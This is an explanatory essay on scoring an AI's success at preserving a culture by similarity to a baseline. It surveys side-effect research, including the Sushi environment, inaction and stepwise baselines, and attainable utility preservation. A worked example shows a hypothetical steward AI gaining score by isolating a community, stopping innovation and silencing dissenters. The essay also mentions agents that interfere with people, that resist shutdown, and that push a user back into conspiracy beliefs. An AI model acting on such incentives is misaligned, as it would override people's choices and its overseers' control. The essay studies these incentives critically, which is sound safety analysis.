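# Freezing a Culture to Keep It the Same: How Similarity Scores Reward Stasis, and Whether Limits on Change Help

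## How a culture's survival might be scored for an AI

Cultural preservation means keeping a community's language, practices and beliefs in use from one generation to the next. Families do most of this work, with help from schools, religious bodies, archives and governments. AI systems could do some of it. Whoever gives a system that job has to specify what counts as success, which is difficult because every living culture changes, and the definition has to distinguish a culture that has changed from one that has ended.

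People have ordinary reasons to want an AI to help a culture survive. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) cites an estimate that a language goes extinct every ten days. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture* entry, the philosopher Will Kymlicka holds that a culture gives its members a "context for choice", meaning the options they choose among in work, marriage or schooling, and the means of making sense of those options. Where states tried to erase Indigenous cultures, severe dislocation and alienation followed. Someone persuaded by these reasons might want an AI not only to answer questions about a culture accurately, but also to treat the culture's survival as a goal and keep protecting it in situations that nobody foresaw.

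A goal of that kind needs an identity criterion, a rule for deciding whether a culture is still the same one after it changes. In the surveys Talhelm cites, the share of people in Hong Kong who thought it important to teach children responsibility rose from about 19% to 52%. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that Hong Kong's culture had died. But if the answers to every other question had changed as much and the language had disappeared too, many people would say that the old culture had ended, though they would disagree about how much change it took. People can live with that vagueness, but an AI whose goal is the culture's survival needs an answer, because the answer determines which events it should try to prevent.

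One could score a culture's survival by whether its members still speak the language, or whether they still think of themselves as the same people. The easiest rule to give an AI is resemblance, which means the culture survives to the extent that it looks as it did. Many philosophers object to defining a culture by fixed traits, but resemblance is practical because someone can compute it from records without judging which changes were good.

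A similarity score measures how closely a culture's recorded words, practices and beliefs match those of a reference date. If 90 of 100 recorded features still match, the score is 90%. The change in the other ten is drift, which is any change in a culture's recorded features that accumulates over time, whether it comes from conquest or teenage slang. The baseline is the state the culture is compared with. This is usually the starting state, though a designer could also pick a recent state or an estimate of how the culture would have developed without the AI.

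Nobody has an agreed instrument that yields such a score for a whole culture. Linguists and survey researchers have built partial ones.

### Word lists

In the 1950s the American linguist Morris Swadesh drew up a list of about 200 basic meanings, which he later cut to 100. He wanted meanings for which every language has a word and few languages borrow one, such as pronouns, body parts and low numbers. To score a language, a linguist checks whether its ordinary word for each meaning still descends from the word in the ancestor language. English fails on "dog". The Old English word was *hund*, and *Linguistic evidence supports date for Homeric epics* recounts that the newer word *dog* has largely taken over that meaning. The share of words that pass is a similarity score for the language, with the ancestor as the baseline.

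Swadesh thought this score fell at a steady rate, as a radioactive material decays. If a language keeps a proportion r of the list every thousand years, after t thousand years it keeps r to the power t. He put r at 0.86 for the 100-word list, which leaves about 74 words after two thousand years. Robert Lees, another American linguist, got about 0.80 for the 200-word list from 13 pairs of languages with known histories. Given r, a linguist could work backwards from a list to a date, a method called glottochronology.

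The assumption of a steady rate proved wrong. *Phonotactic Diversity Predicts the Time Depth of the World's Language Families* (Rama, 2013) gives the main objections, which are that the choice of words was not objective and that languages lose them at different speeds. Icelandic lost them more slowly than Lees assumed, and East Greenlandic lost them faster. In 1962 the linguists Knut Bergsland and Hans Vogt calculated that Icelandic replaced around 4% of its list per thousand years, while literary Norwegian, a close relative, replaced as much as 20%. The Russian linguist Sergei Starostin later attributed the gap to borrowing. He found that 15 or 16 words on the Norwegian list were loans, mostly from Danish, and that without them the rate fell to five or six words per thousand years. So most of the measured drift in Norwegian came from contact with neighbours. The score alone could not show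 this, because a loanword lowers it by one point, just as a native replacement does.

Words on the same list also change at very different speeds. Pagel's *Correction* (2025), which revises earlier figures on number words, gives an average half-life of 3,465 years for basic Indo-European words, the time over which a word has an even chance of being replaced. The fastest-changing word has a half-life of 1,066 years. The slowest, which include *two*, *three*, *five* and *who*, have a half-life of 147,000 years, a figure extrapolated from their rate of change because the language family is only some thousands of years old. Austronesian words have an average half-life of 1,980 years.

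These figures make word lists a poor guide over any period in which people would be supervising an AI. At Pagel's average Indo-European rate, a 200-word list loses about two words in fifty years. The list also leaves out most of what people mean by a culture, including its songs, law and grammar. A community could convert to a new religion and keep a perfect score. Some of the losses the list records are hardly losses. *Hund* survives as *hound*, with a narrower meaning, and according to *Semantic Factors Predict the Rate of Lexical Replacement of Content Words*, a word missing from a list may well survive in this way.

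### Survey answers

Attitudes change faster than core vocabulary. Since 1981 the World Values Survey has recorded people's views on religion, family, politics and other subjects in a growing number of countries. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) converts the survey answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries into cultural distances. The formula comes from population genetics, where it measures how much two populations differ in their gene variants. The paper treats each survey question as a location in the genome and each answer as a variant.

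The distance between two populations on a yes-or-no question is (T − W) / T, where T is the chance that two people drawn at random from the combined populations disagree, and W is the average chance that two people drawn from the same population disagree. Suppose 80% of one population says yes and 40% of another population of equal size does. In the combined population 60% say yes, so T is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. Within the two populations the chances of disagreement are 0.32 and 0.48, so W is 0.40 and the distance is 0.08 / 0.48, about 0.17. The distance is 0 if the same share of each population says yes, and 1 if each population is unanimous but they give opposite answers. The distance between two countries is the average over all the questions.

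The distance from the United States was 0.026 for Canada, 0.115 for Japan and 0.234 for Egypt. The formula would work equally well on one country's answers in two different years, and one minus the distance would then be a similarity score.

A single distance score leaves out a lot of information. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102), yet they are 0.261 from each other, further apart than the United States and Egypt. A culture could therefore change in two very different ways and get about the same score. The regions of India differ from one another by 0.11 on average, nearly as much as the United States differs from Japan, so a single baseline for "Indian culture" would average over populations that differ considerably. People in some countries also favour the extreme options on any questionnaire. Muthukrishna and colleagues merged "very important"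 with "rather important" to avoid counting this habit as a difference of belief, but the merging also removed real changes of degree between those two answers.

In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) measured change by degree, comparing each country with its own past. They built their collection to test language models, but its survey half directly measures drift. It contains 10,360 cases in which people in the same country were asked the same question in two different years between 1985 and 2022. For each case, they calculated how far people would have to move along the answer scale to turn the earlier spread of answers into the later one, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Only about a quarter of the cases moved by 0.03 or less, their threshold for "stable".

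The amount of drift a score shows depends heavily on how finely it measures opinion. One of their examples is Bangladesh, where the share of people who called army rule a "very bad" way of governing fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, a shift of about 0.25 on this scale. "Very bad" remained the most common answer, so a score based only on the most common answer would have shown no change. The same is true of 68% of the cases in which opinion had shifted.

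On any fine-grained measure, cultures normally drift. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, placed 40 countries on a two-dimensional map of values and classed only four as low-change between about 1999 and 2023. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that 76 national cultures had grown further apart since 1981. Talhelm reports that the variation between countries rose 28% across 40 value questions.

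Surveys also miss a lot. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that theirs covers reported attitudes but not everyday customs or material culture, and that national percentages can hide differences between groups. A survey may even fail to distinguish two cultures. In Northern Ireland, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catholics and Protestants gave largely overlapping answers about their values despite the deep division between them.

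### Optimisers and Goodhart's law

Researchers usually compute these numbers after the fact, and speakers don't choose their words to affect Swadesh list comparisons. Evaluators already grade AI models on how closely their picture of a country matches its latest survey, which Daryani and colleagues call snapshot alignment, but this tests the models' knowledge. If an AI is rewarded for the state of the culture itself, it can raise its score by influencing the culture.

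An optimiser is an agent that searches for the actions that score highest on its objective. A simple example is a route planner that compares possible routes and returns the quickest. A more capable optimiser considers more kinds of action and predicts their effects better. However capable it is, an optimiser gives no weight to anything its objective leaves out. For example, a route planner that scores routes only by travel time will send lorries past a school to save a minute.

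Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure that tracks a goal under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once someone pursues the measure hard. Normally a community that keeps the hundred words on the list also keeps its language, because both depend on children growing up among speakers and nobody is working on the list directly. An AI with the list as its objective could drill every child in the hundred words and get full marks while the rest of the language disappeared.

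Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, an anthropological critique of how engineers give AI systems human values, argues that a score and its goal diverge whenever a quantified value becomes a target. Her historical parallel comes from James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began to manage woodland for timber alone, with trees at regular intervals and no undergrowth. Timber production rose, but the soil slowly degraded and the forests became more vulnerable to storms and disease. The damage became visible only after several generations. The parallel fits slow harms that a score does not register, but it is one case, and the paper offers arguments and examples rather than experiments. Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb and doesn't specify how hard a score can be optimized before it diverges from the goal, so someone has to work that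 out for each score.

Schmer-Galunder also draws on *The Score* (2026), in which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that a metric may represent a value correctly today but then fixes the value at that stage of its development. People who work towards the number may stop asking what they care about. Schmer-Galunder adds that the problem is worse when the metric comes from the past, because an AI trained on historical data picks up what people expressed under conditions that may no longer exist.

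A similarity score whose baseline is the culture at one moment falls when members later revise their own customs for reasons they find good, just as it would if an invader imposed the changes. This problem is separate from Goodhart's law, since it would remain even if the measure were perfect and nobody could game it.

Faced with those lost points, an optimiser might raise the score most by teaching and keeping records, or by preventing the changes, including the ones that members want. The first question is whether a similarity score rewards stopping change. If it does, a designer's natural response is to permit some change without penalty, either up to a fixed total or up to a set amount each year. The second question is whether such limits solve the problem.

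## A simulated agent that stops the world from changing

Researchers have tried to reduce side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while doing its task, by rewarding artificial agents for leaving things as they were. A robot carrying a box across a room, for example, may break a vase on the way. Its designers can't list every object it should avoid, so they would like a general penalty for changing the room. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows in small simulations that such a penalty can also make an agent prevent people from changing things.

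### The Sushi environment

One of the simulations, the Sushi environment, is a restaurant on a grid of squares. A dish of sushi sits on a conveyor belt that moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can go left and then down, leaving the dish alone, or step into the dish's square, which pushes the sushi off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps. The task doesn't involve the sushi, but the designers want the agent to let the person eat.

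The designers subtract a penalty from the agent's points, so that its reward at each step is

r − β × d(s; b)

where r is the points it earned on the task, s is the state of the restaurant after its action, and b is the baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from b, and β sets how heavily the deviation counts against the task.

For d, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become for the agent to bring about each possible state:

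d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(b; x) is how easily the agent could reach x from the baseline, and R(s; x) is how easily it can reach x from the present state. This reachability is γ to the power n if the quickest route takes n steps, where γ is a discount factor of 1 or slightly less, and 0 if there is no route. Because of the "max", states that became harder to reach add to the penalty, but states that became easier to reach don't reduce it.

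Suppose a room holds two vases. It has four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. At the start, the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, so with γ = 1 the deviation from the start is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the deviation is 0.75.

Using the starting state as the baseline, the obvious choice, made the agent behave badly in the Sushi environment. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state with that sushi in it, and all those states add to the penalty. Pushing the dish off the belt keeps them reachable, so the agent did that. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and usually left the dish alone. Removing the dish is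 an example of interference, in which an agent protects its score by preventing a change it did not cause.

The researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that produced the best behaviour, but the result was still 0. Both routes earned the same 50 points, so even a tiny penalty could settle the choice. This is a weakness of the experiment, because the agent lost no points by interfering. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) removed this weakness in a later version, where the agent had to take a longer path to reach the dish. An agent with a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable still made the detour to take the sushi in every episode.

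With a cruder measure of deviation, the agent did not interfere, but only because nothing it did could change the penalty. The measure checked only whether the agent could return to the exact starting state. With the belt moving, it never could, so the penalty stayed at its maximum. An AI that had to keep a culture completely unchanged would be in the same position. After the first change, it would have no reason to resist further changes or protect what was left. A similarity score, however, falls gradually, so it keeps rewarding the AI for preventing the next change.

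### Baselines in which the agent does nothing

One remedy is to compare the present with the inaction baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent is not penalised when the dish is eaten. With this baseline, the agent behaved nearly ideally in the Sushi environment with every penalty in the 2018 experiments.

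The inaction baseline failed in another environment, where a belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off. In the baseline the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected the points, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, meaning that the agent undoes the effects of its own useful work. Whether it happened depended on how deviation was measured. With γ below 1, saving the vase moved the broken-vase states a few steps further away, which was enough for a small, recurring penalty. With γ = 1, relative reachability ignores reversible changes, and the agent left the vase off the belt.

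An AI that helps a culture could have the same incentive. Suppose it gets a one-off reward for bringing a dying craft back into use. The craft is extinct in the inaction baseline, so the AI is penalised for as long as anyone practises it.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so there is no further penalty to avoid.

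Their measure of deviation, attainable utility preservation, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and the sum runs over a set of goals other than the task. For each goal, Q is the total reward the agent could expect if it took that action now and pursued the goal from then on. The designers scale the penalty, multiply it by a weight and subtract it from the task reward. The goals can be random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The agent also pays for becoming more able to achieve a goal. Otherwise it could avoid being switched off without any penalty, since an agent that is still running can achieve more than one that isn't.

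With the stepwise baseline, this agent passed all five of the paper's tests. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline instead, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. So two research groups, using different measures, found that an agent interfered when the baseline was the starting state.

The stepwise baseline has a different problem because it treats the effects of the agent's earlier actions as part of the default outcome. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent leaves a house to go to the shop, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. A designer can penalize the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by going back to close the door. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers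 to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that closing the door is also offsetting, but of a kind people want. None of the baselines they reviewed allowed this kind of offsetting while preventing the harmful kind.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it has no reason to smash the vase afterwards. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no end point, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist shutdown. Both objections apply to keeping a culture alive, a task that is never finished.

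Doing nothing may not be safe either. An agent driving a car will crash if it does nothing. Similarly, if an AI had taken over all the teaching in a minority language, the stepwise baseline at any moment would be a community whose lessons had just stopped.

### A test for interference incentives

The 2020 paper gives a formal test for whether a reward creates an interference incentive. Take away the task, so that the agent receives only the extra reward meant to discourage side effects. Let π′ be the default policy, such as doing nothing, and let W(π) be the total extra reward the agent can expect from following a policy π, with later rewards discounted. There is an interference incentive if some policy π_int exists for which

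W(π_int) > W(π′)

In other words, an agent with no task would still do better by departing from the default.

The paper's example has two states, old and new. By default the old state turns into the new one, and nothing can turn it back, but the agent can choose to stay in the old state. Its extra reward depends on how well it could perform an unknown future task. Let F₀ be the probability that this task requires the old state and F₁ the probability that it requires the new one. An agent that has stayed can do an old-state task at once, worth 1, or move and do a new-state task one step later, worth γ. An agent that followed the default can do only the new-state task. Apart from terms common to both, staying is worth F₀ + γF₁ and following the default is worth F₁. Staying wins whenever

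F₀ > (1 − γ)F₁

If γ is 0.99, the agent will prevent the change unless the future task is more than a hundred times as likely to need the new state as the old one. When the two are equally likely, preventing the change has a value of 0.995, compared with 0.5 for the default of letting it happen. Preventing it is worth more because the agent can still allow the change later but can't undo it.

A similarity score measured against the starting state meets the condition even more easily. If a culture drifts when the AI does nothing, and the AI can slow that drift even slightly, some policy scores higher than doing nothing. The next section gives a numerical example with a hypothetical AI called the steward.

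The test doesn't show that the AI will do anything harmful, because teaching children an old song and banning foreign music both count as departures from the default. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), research on side effects uses the baseline to measure and limit an agent's impact, not to judge its performance. For an AI that preserves a culture, similarity is the measure of performance, and people deploy it because they dislike what would happen by default.

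If the AI's only goal were to keep the culture as it would have been without the AI, it could get a perfect score by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) found a similar "inaction trap" in training, where a penalty with no reward for results reduced task success to zero in every run. So the designer would need to reward the AI separately for something useful, such as running a school or a translation service, and use the inaction baseline to check its other effects.

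### A predicted future as a script

Even then, the inaction baseline can reward control over people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called such rewards "stasis incentives". Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, presents the argument using a hypothetical AI that is very capable and has to complete a task while keeping the world as close as possible to the state it would have reached if the AI had done nothing.

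Any useful action changes what people do next. They notice and respond when their cancer has gone or someone has painted their cars pink. Each response is a deviation from the baseline, which the AI can reduce by cancelling the response. Arbital gives the example of an AI that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done without the AI. Another AI cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths constant. A third spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on its predicted course.

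These are thought experiments that assume an AI with enormous power. The Sushi environment couldn't have revealed the problem, because the person at the end of the belt does the same thing whatever the agent does, whereas people in a real community would respond to an AI living among them.

An inaction baseline applied to a culture makes the AI's forecast of what would happen without it into a target. Suppose an AI runs a translation service for a small community. It predicts that without the service, 30% of families would give up the local language within twenty years and the autumn festival would lapse. With the service, families have less need of the national language, and only 10% give up the local one. Some of the young people hear about the forecast and revive the festival. People who wanted the culture to survive would welcome both outcomes, but both deviate from the baseline, and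 the AI could correct this by discouraging the language and the festival.

The forecast would also cover opinions. A perfect forecast given to an AI deployed in Bangladesh in 1996 would have included the fall in strong opposition to army rule. The AI would have had a reason to keep that fall on schedule, even if Bangladeshis changed their minds after talking to it. Members of the culture could change as much as predicted, but not because of anything they learned from the AI.

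Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline rests on an assumption about how the world comes to be arranged well. The starting state is the right comparison if people had already arranged things well when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline fits if processes already under way would have arranged them well. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to the agent. This baseline suits a culture best, and it removes most of the reason to hold people to an old forecast, since pushing them back towards it is itself a departure from what they would do if the AI now left them alone.

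It doesn't remove the problem entirely. Arbital also describes an AI that uses its first task to install a weather-control system, so that its later actions will disturb the weather less. An AI that expected to work with a community for decades could similarly lower its future penalties by first making people less responsive to it.

### Chaos and luck

All of this assumes that someone can work out what would have happened without the AI. Krakovna and colleagues' final method gives the agent credit for a future task only to the extent that a reference agent following the default could do it too. They proved that this gives the agent no incentive to interfere, but only in environments without randomness. In their simulations, interference in the Sushi environment fell from 1 per episode to 0, and from 0.64 to 0.05 in a version that used a neural network to estimate the rewards.

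Chance makes the comparison harder. In the paper's example, a person who walks into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person when they would knock it over, and it shouldn't break the vase when they wouldn't, so it has to know which case it is in. A programmer can find this out in a simulation by rerunning it with the same random numbers, which nobody can do with a community's history.

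In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow into large ones, comparing outcomes with the inaction baseline may give the AI almost no useful information. Lindner and colleagues argue that every action in such a system leads to a state far from the baseline. A heavy penalty makes the agent do nothing, while a light one may let it cause harm, because the penalty doesn't separate harmful changes from ordinary chaotic variation. The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable, because it foresees more of the differences. Arbital adds that if the agent will disturb every air molecule anyway, it might as well move them in whatever way serves its goals.

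Parts of a culture are probably chaotic in this sense. A new school changes who meets and marries whom, and within a generation the community consists of different people than it would have without the school. The share of people who speak the language is likely to be more predictable, so a score built from such percentages would be less affected. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of comparing two exact histories, but in 2021 they knew of no working version. For a culture, this would mean using a range of likely futures instead of a single one, and the AI would still have a reason to steer people away from the unlikely ones.

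### Later uses of these baselines

Tests of agents built on language models again use the starting state as a baseline. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares an isolated copy of some office software before and after an agent works in it. The task must account for every difference, except in exempt fields such as timestamps. This rule is safe because nobody else is using that copy. In *EnvOS* (2026), appointments move and someone revises a policy while the agents work. Grading by Agent-Diff's rule there would penalize an agent for other people's edits, and training on those grades could teach it to block them.

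So far, the more common fault may be that tests are too lenient about side effects. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examined two tests whose verdicts also serve as training rewards. One of them, called once after the agent submitted a form, passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in a field nobody asked for. Such rewards give agents little incentive to keep things from changing.

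Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds one of these penalties into a new design. Attainable utility preservation is the fourth of its five goals, ranked below deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth. Nayebi defines doing nothing as leaving the world as it is. This is harmless in a one-step game, but in a world that changes by itself it would make the previous state the baseline. The agent could then interfere to prevent change again, though only where the three higher goals allowed it.

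A penalty for change can also stop an agent from helping. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used the stepwise baseline in a simulation where an agent has to smash a large water vat to free a person trapped inside. With only the task reward and the penalty, the agent rescued the person in at most 0.3% of episodes. Adding a reward based on how each action changed the prospects of someone in the trapped person's position raised the rate above 99%. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still compares actions with a reference action but penalises only harm. An AI designed this way would have no reason to undo a festival's revival, as long as someone had told it which cultural changes were harmful.

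*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the more basic objection that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. In the Sushi environment, the eaten dish counted as a loss because the agent could no longer do anything with it, and the formula did not include the person's hunger. An AI with a complete archive of a community's songs and rituals could keep its own ability to restage any of them while the community lost the freedom to change them.

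## A worked example: an AI rewarded for keeping a community as it was

The steward is a hypothetical AI that looks after a small community, and its reward is the community's similarity score. Its record of the community contains 200 words, practices and common answers to survey questions. Each of these items has a 0.5% chance of changing in any year, so about one changes a year. Innovation accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that chance, contact with outsiders for another 0.2, and internal dissent for 0.1. Innovation means that members make something new, such as a song or a way of storing grain, and dissent means that they reject something old.

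The numbers are invented for illustration. An item with these odds has a 50% chance of changing within about 138 years, so it is far less stable than the basic words Pagel studied.

The score is the share of items that have never changed. If p is an item's yearly chance of changing, the expected score after T years is

(1 − p)^T

If the steward does nothing, p is 0.005 and the score after 50 years is 0.995^50, or 78%. If it cuts off contact by closing the road and jamming foreign broadcasts, only innovation and dissent are left, so p falls to 0.003 and the score rises to 86%. If the steward also stops innovation, the score is 95%. Silencing the dissenters as well brings it to 100%.

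All of this is interference. The formula does not explicitly favour a community without critics, but critics lower its value, so an optimiser with only this objective will suppress all three sources if it can. The example assumes that it can and that suppression works perfectly.

Suppressing one source of change also increases the gain from suppressing the next. Over 200 years, silencing dissenters adds 8 points if contact and innovation continue, because they would have changed many of the same items anyway. If the steward has already stopped contact and innovation, silencing dissenters adds 18 points.

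Real sources of change are not independent of one another, unlike those in this example. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models contact between populations, in which migrants bring practices that combine with local ones to produce further innovations. If half of the community's innovation depended on contact in this way, closing the road would by itself reduce p to 0.002 and raise the score to 90%, so a steward that could use only one kind of suppression would choose isolation.

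### Charging the steward for suppression

A designer who foresaw this might add a penalty. Suppose the steward loses 0.06, or six percentage points, once for each source it suppresses. The table gives the expected scores as percentages, before and after the penalty.

| Sources suppressed | 50 years | After charge | 200 years | After charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 77.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
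| Contact | 86.1 | 80.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Contact and innovation | 95.1 | 83.1 | 81.9 | 69.9 |
| All three | 100 | 82.0 | 100 | 82.0 |

Over 50 years, the best plan is to stop contact and innovation but leave the dissenters alone, because silencing them would add 4.9 points and incur a six-point penalty. The margin is small enough that a penalty rate of 0.045 would have reversed the result. Over 200 years, the best plan is to suppress everything, because silencing the dissenters adds 18.1 points and the penalty is still six.

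The steward incurs the penalty once, however long the suppression lasts, but each further year of suppression prevents more changes. Under this penalty, it suppresses nothing if its horizon, the number of years it plans for, is 33 years or less. With a horizon of 34 to 61 years it stops contact and innovation, and with a horizon of 62 years or more it also stops dissent.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) proves a similar result for an AI that can change what a person wants. In the theorem, the AI can make one irreversible change to the person, and may lose some reward while making it. If the average reward per step afterwards is higher than the AI could get by leaving the person alone, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to make the change. The theorem is about rewards that follow the person's current wishes, which a similarity score doesn't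 do, but the reasoning about a one-off loss of reward still applies.

Raising the one-off charge would deter full suppression at every horizon only if each charge were at least a third of the maximum score. In the very long run, every item changes unless all three sources of change stop, so stopping them gains the AI nearly the maximum score, and it incurs three charges for doing so.

Shortening the horizon works in the table, but only because there is a charge. Without one, even a steward that looked a single year ahead would gain half a point by suppressing everything. A short horizon can also create bad incentives. The 2024 paper describes a recommender system that shows clickbait if it plans one step ahead but avoids it if it plans further, because users who have seen too much clickbait lose trust in the recommendations. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove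 every incentive to influence people. A designer who wants a culture to outlast its present members can also hardly use a steward that ignores the next generation.

It makes more sense to let the penalty grow with time. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, built a planner on this principle for simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. In one example, an agent can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing ice, but half the time it falls through and is stuck until the episode ends at step 50. They count a fall as taking the whole episode, so crossing takes 30 steps on average and a 20-step detour is better. In a 25-step episode, crossing would average 17.5 steps, so the agent should cross. With this kind of penalty, a longer horizon makes the agent more careful.

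The same thing happens to the steward if it is penalized 0.0012 a year for each source it suppresses, which totals the same 0.06 over 50 years. Over 200 years the penalty reaches 0.24 per source, and the best plan is to suppress nothing. But this depends on rewarding the steward only once, for its score in the final year. If it is rewarded for its score every year, an item it saves in year 5 adds to its reward each year until the end, and the benefit again outgrows the penalty. Even a penalty of 0.06 a year for each source would then fail to protect the dissenters over horizons of 124 years or more.

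### How the wording of the score changes the abuse

So far the score has been the share of items that have never changed. Two other definitions sound similar. Endpoint similarity compares the final state with the starting state and ignores changes in between. Total drift adds up every change along the way.

Suppose an autumn festival lapses in year 10, and some members want to revive it in year 30. Under the original wording, the festival was lost for good in year 10, so the steward has no reason to encourage or prevent a revival. Under endpoint similarity, a revival regains the lost point, so the steward has a reason to cause one whether or not anybody wants it. Under total drift, the lapse counts as one change and a revival would count as another, so the steward has a reason to prevent the revival.

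Endpoint similarity therefore permits forced restoration. The steward could let people live as they like for 49 years, then spend the fiftieth making them restore the 44 or so items that had changed. A penalty for suppressing contact, innovation or dissent would not deter this plan, which suppresses none of them until the last year and perhaps not even then. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a parallel example, in which an AI can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the AI's reward reflects what Bob wanted at the start, and he was already a conspiracy theorist, the AI has a reason to keep him one. If he recovers and no longer wants the AI's influence, its best policy is to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist.

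Total drift would penalise some of the changes that people who care about a culture most want. The Inughuit of north-west Greenland were isolated between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. *Introducing the North Water*, a history of the region, reports that they had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears when outsiders reached them in 1817. Later in the century, about 16 migrants from Baffin Island taught them to make and use all three. A steward scored on endpoint similarity to the Inughuit of 1600 would have welcomed the migrants, but one scored on total drift would have done better by keeping them out, because the kayak's return would have counted as a second change on top of its loss.

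For beliefs, the designer also has to choose between scoring the average and scoring the spread. A community might have 1,000 members who rate the importance of the ancestral rites from 0 to 10. At the start, 900 answer 9 and 100 answer 1, for an average of 8.2. A generation later, 800 answer 9 and 200 answer 1, for an average of 7.4.

A steward scored on the average can restore it to 8.2 by expelling 111 of the 200 dissenters. It could also reach 8.2 by leaving the dissenters as they are and moving everyone else's answer from 9 to 10, or by persuading the whole community to answer 8 or 9, which would leave no dissenters.

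Scoring the whole spread of answers, as Saha and colleagues did when they measured drift, rules out those repairs. The steward now has to keep about a tenth of the members at 1. That preserves some dissent but fixes the number of dissenters. If 30 of them change their minds, the steward has to win them back or find 30 others to take their place, and a reform movement that begins with a tenth of the members can never grow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which simulates personal AI assistants that follow their users' past preferences, lists "value lock-in" and "normative mode collapse", a loss of variety in norms, as separate risks. A score on the spread would guard against mode collapse by locking in the current mix of values.

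None of these wordings protects anything outside the 200 items. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a world with several features that people value and limited resources, so that having more of one feature eventually means having less of another. They prove that if an AI's objective mentions only some of these features and the AI settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the AI could lower an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective mentions.

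In the steward's community, the scarce resource might be people's evenings. If the record includes the festival songs but not the jokes, card games and lullabies, the steward gains by having people rehearse the songs every evening. The theorem overstates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that the AI can always gain by improving the features on its list. A similarity score stops at 100%, and a steward that has reached it has no reason to take more evenings or to give any back.

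Supervisors might not notice the loss for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system whose designers value four things but include only two in its objective. The total value of all four rises at first and only later falls. They show that people can, in theory, avoid the loss by changing the objective at regular intervals in response to what the AI has neglected. For the steward, that would mean adding to the record over time, which would depend on someone remembering what it left out, such as the lullabies.

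### Does isolation preserve a culture?

Closing the road raises the steward's score because the example assumes that a community left to itself keeps what it has. Some research suggests that small, isolated populations lose things instead, contrary to what many people believe about remote communities.

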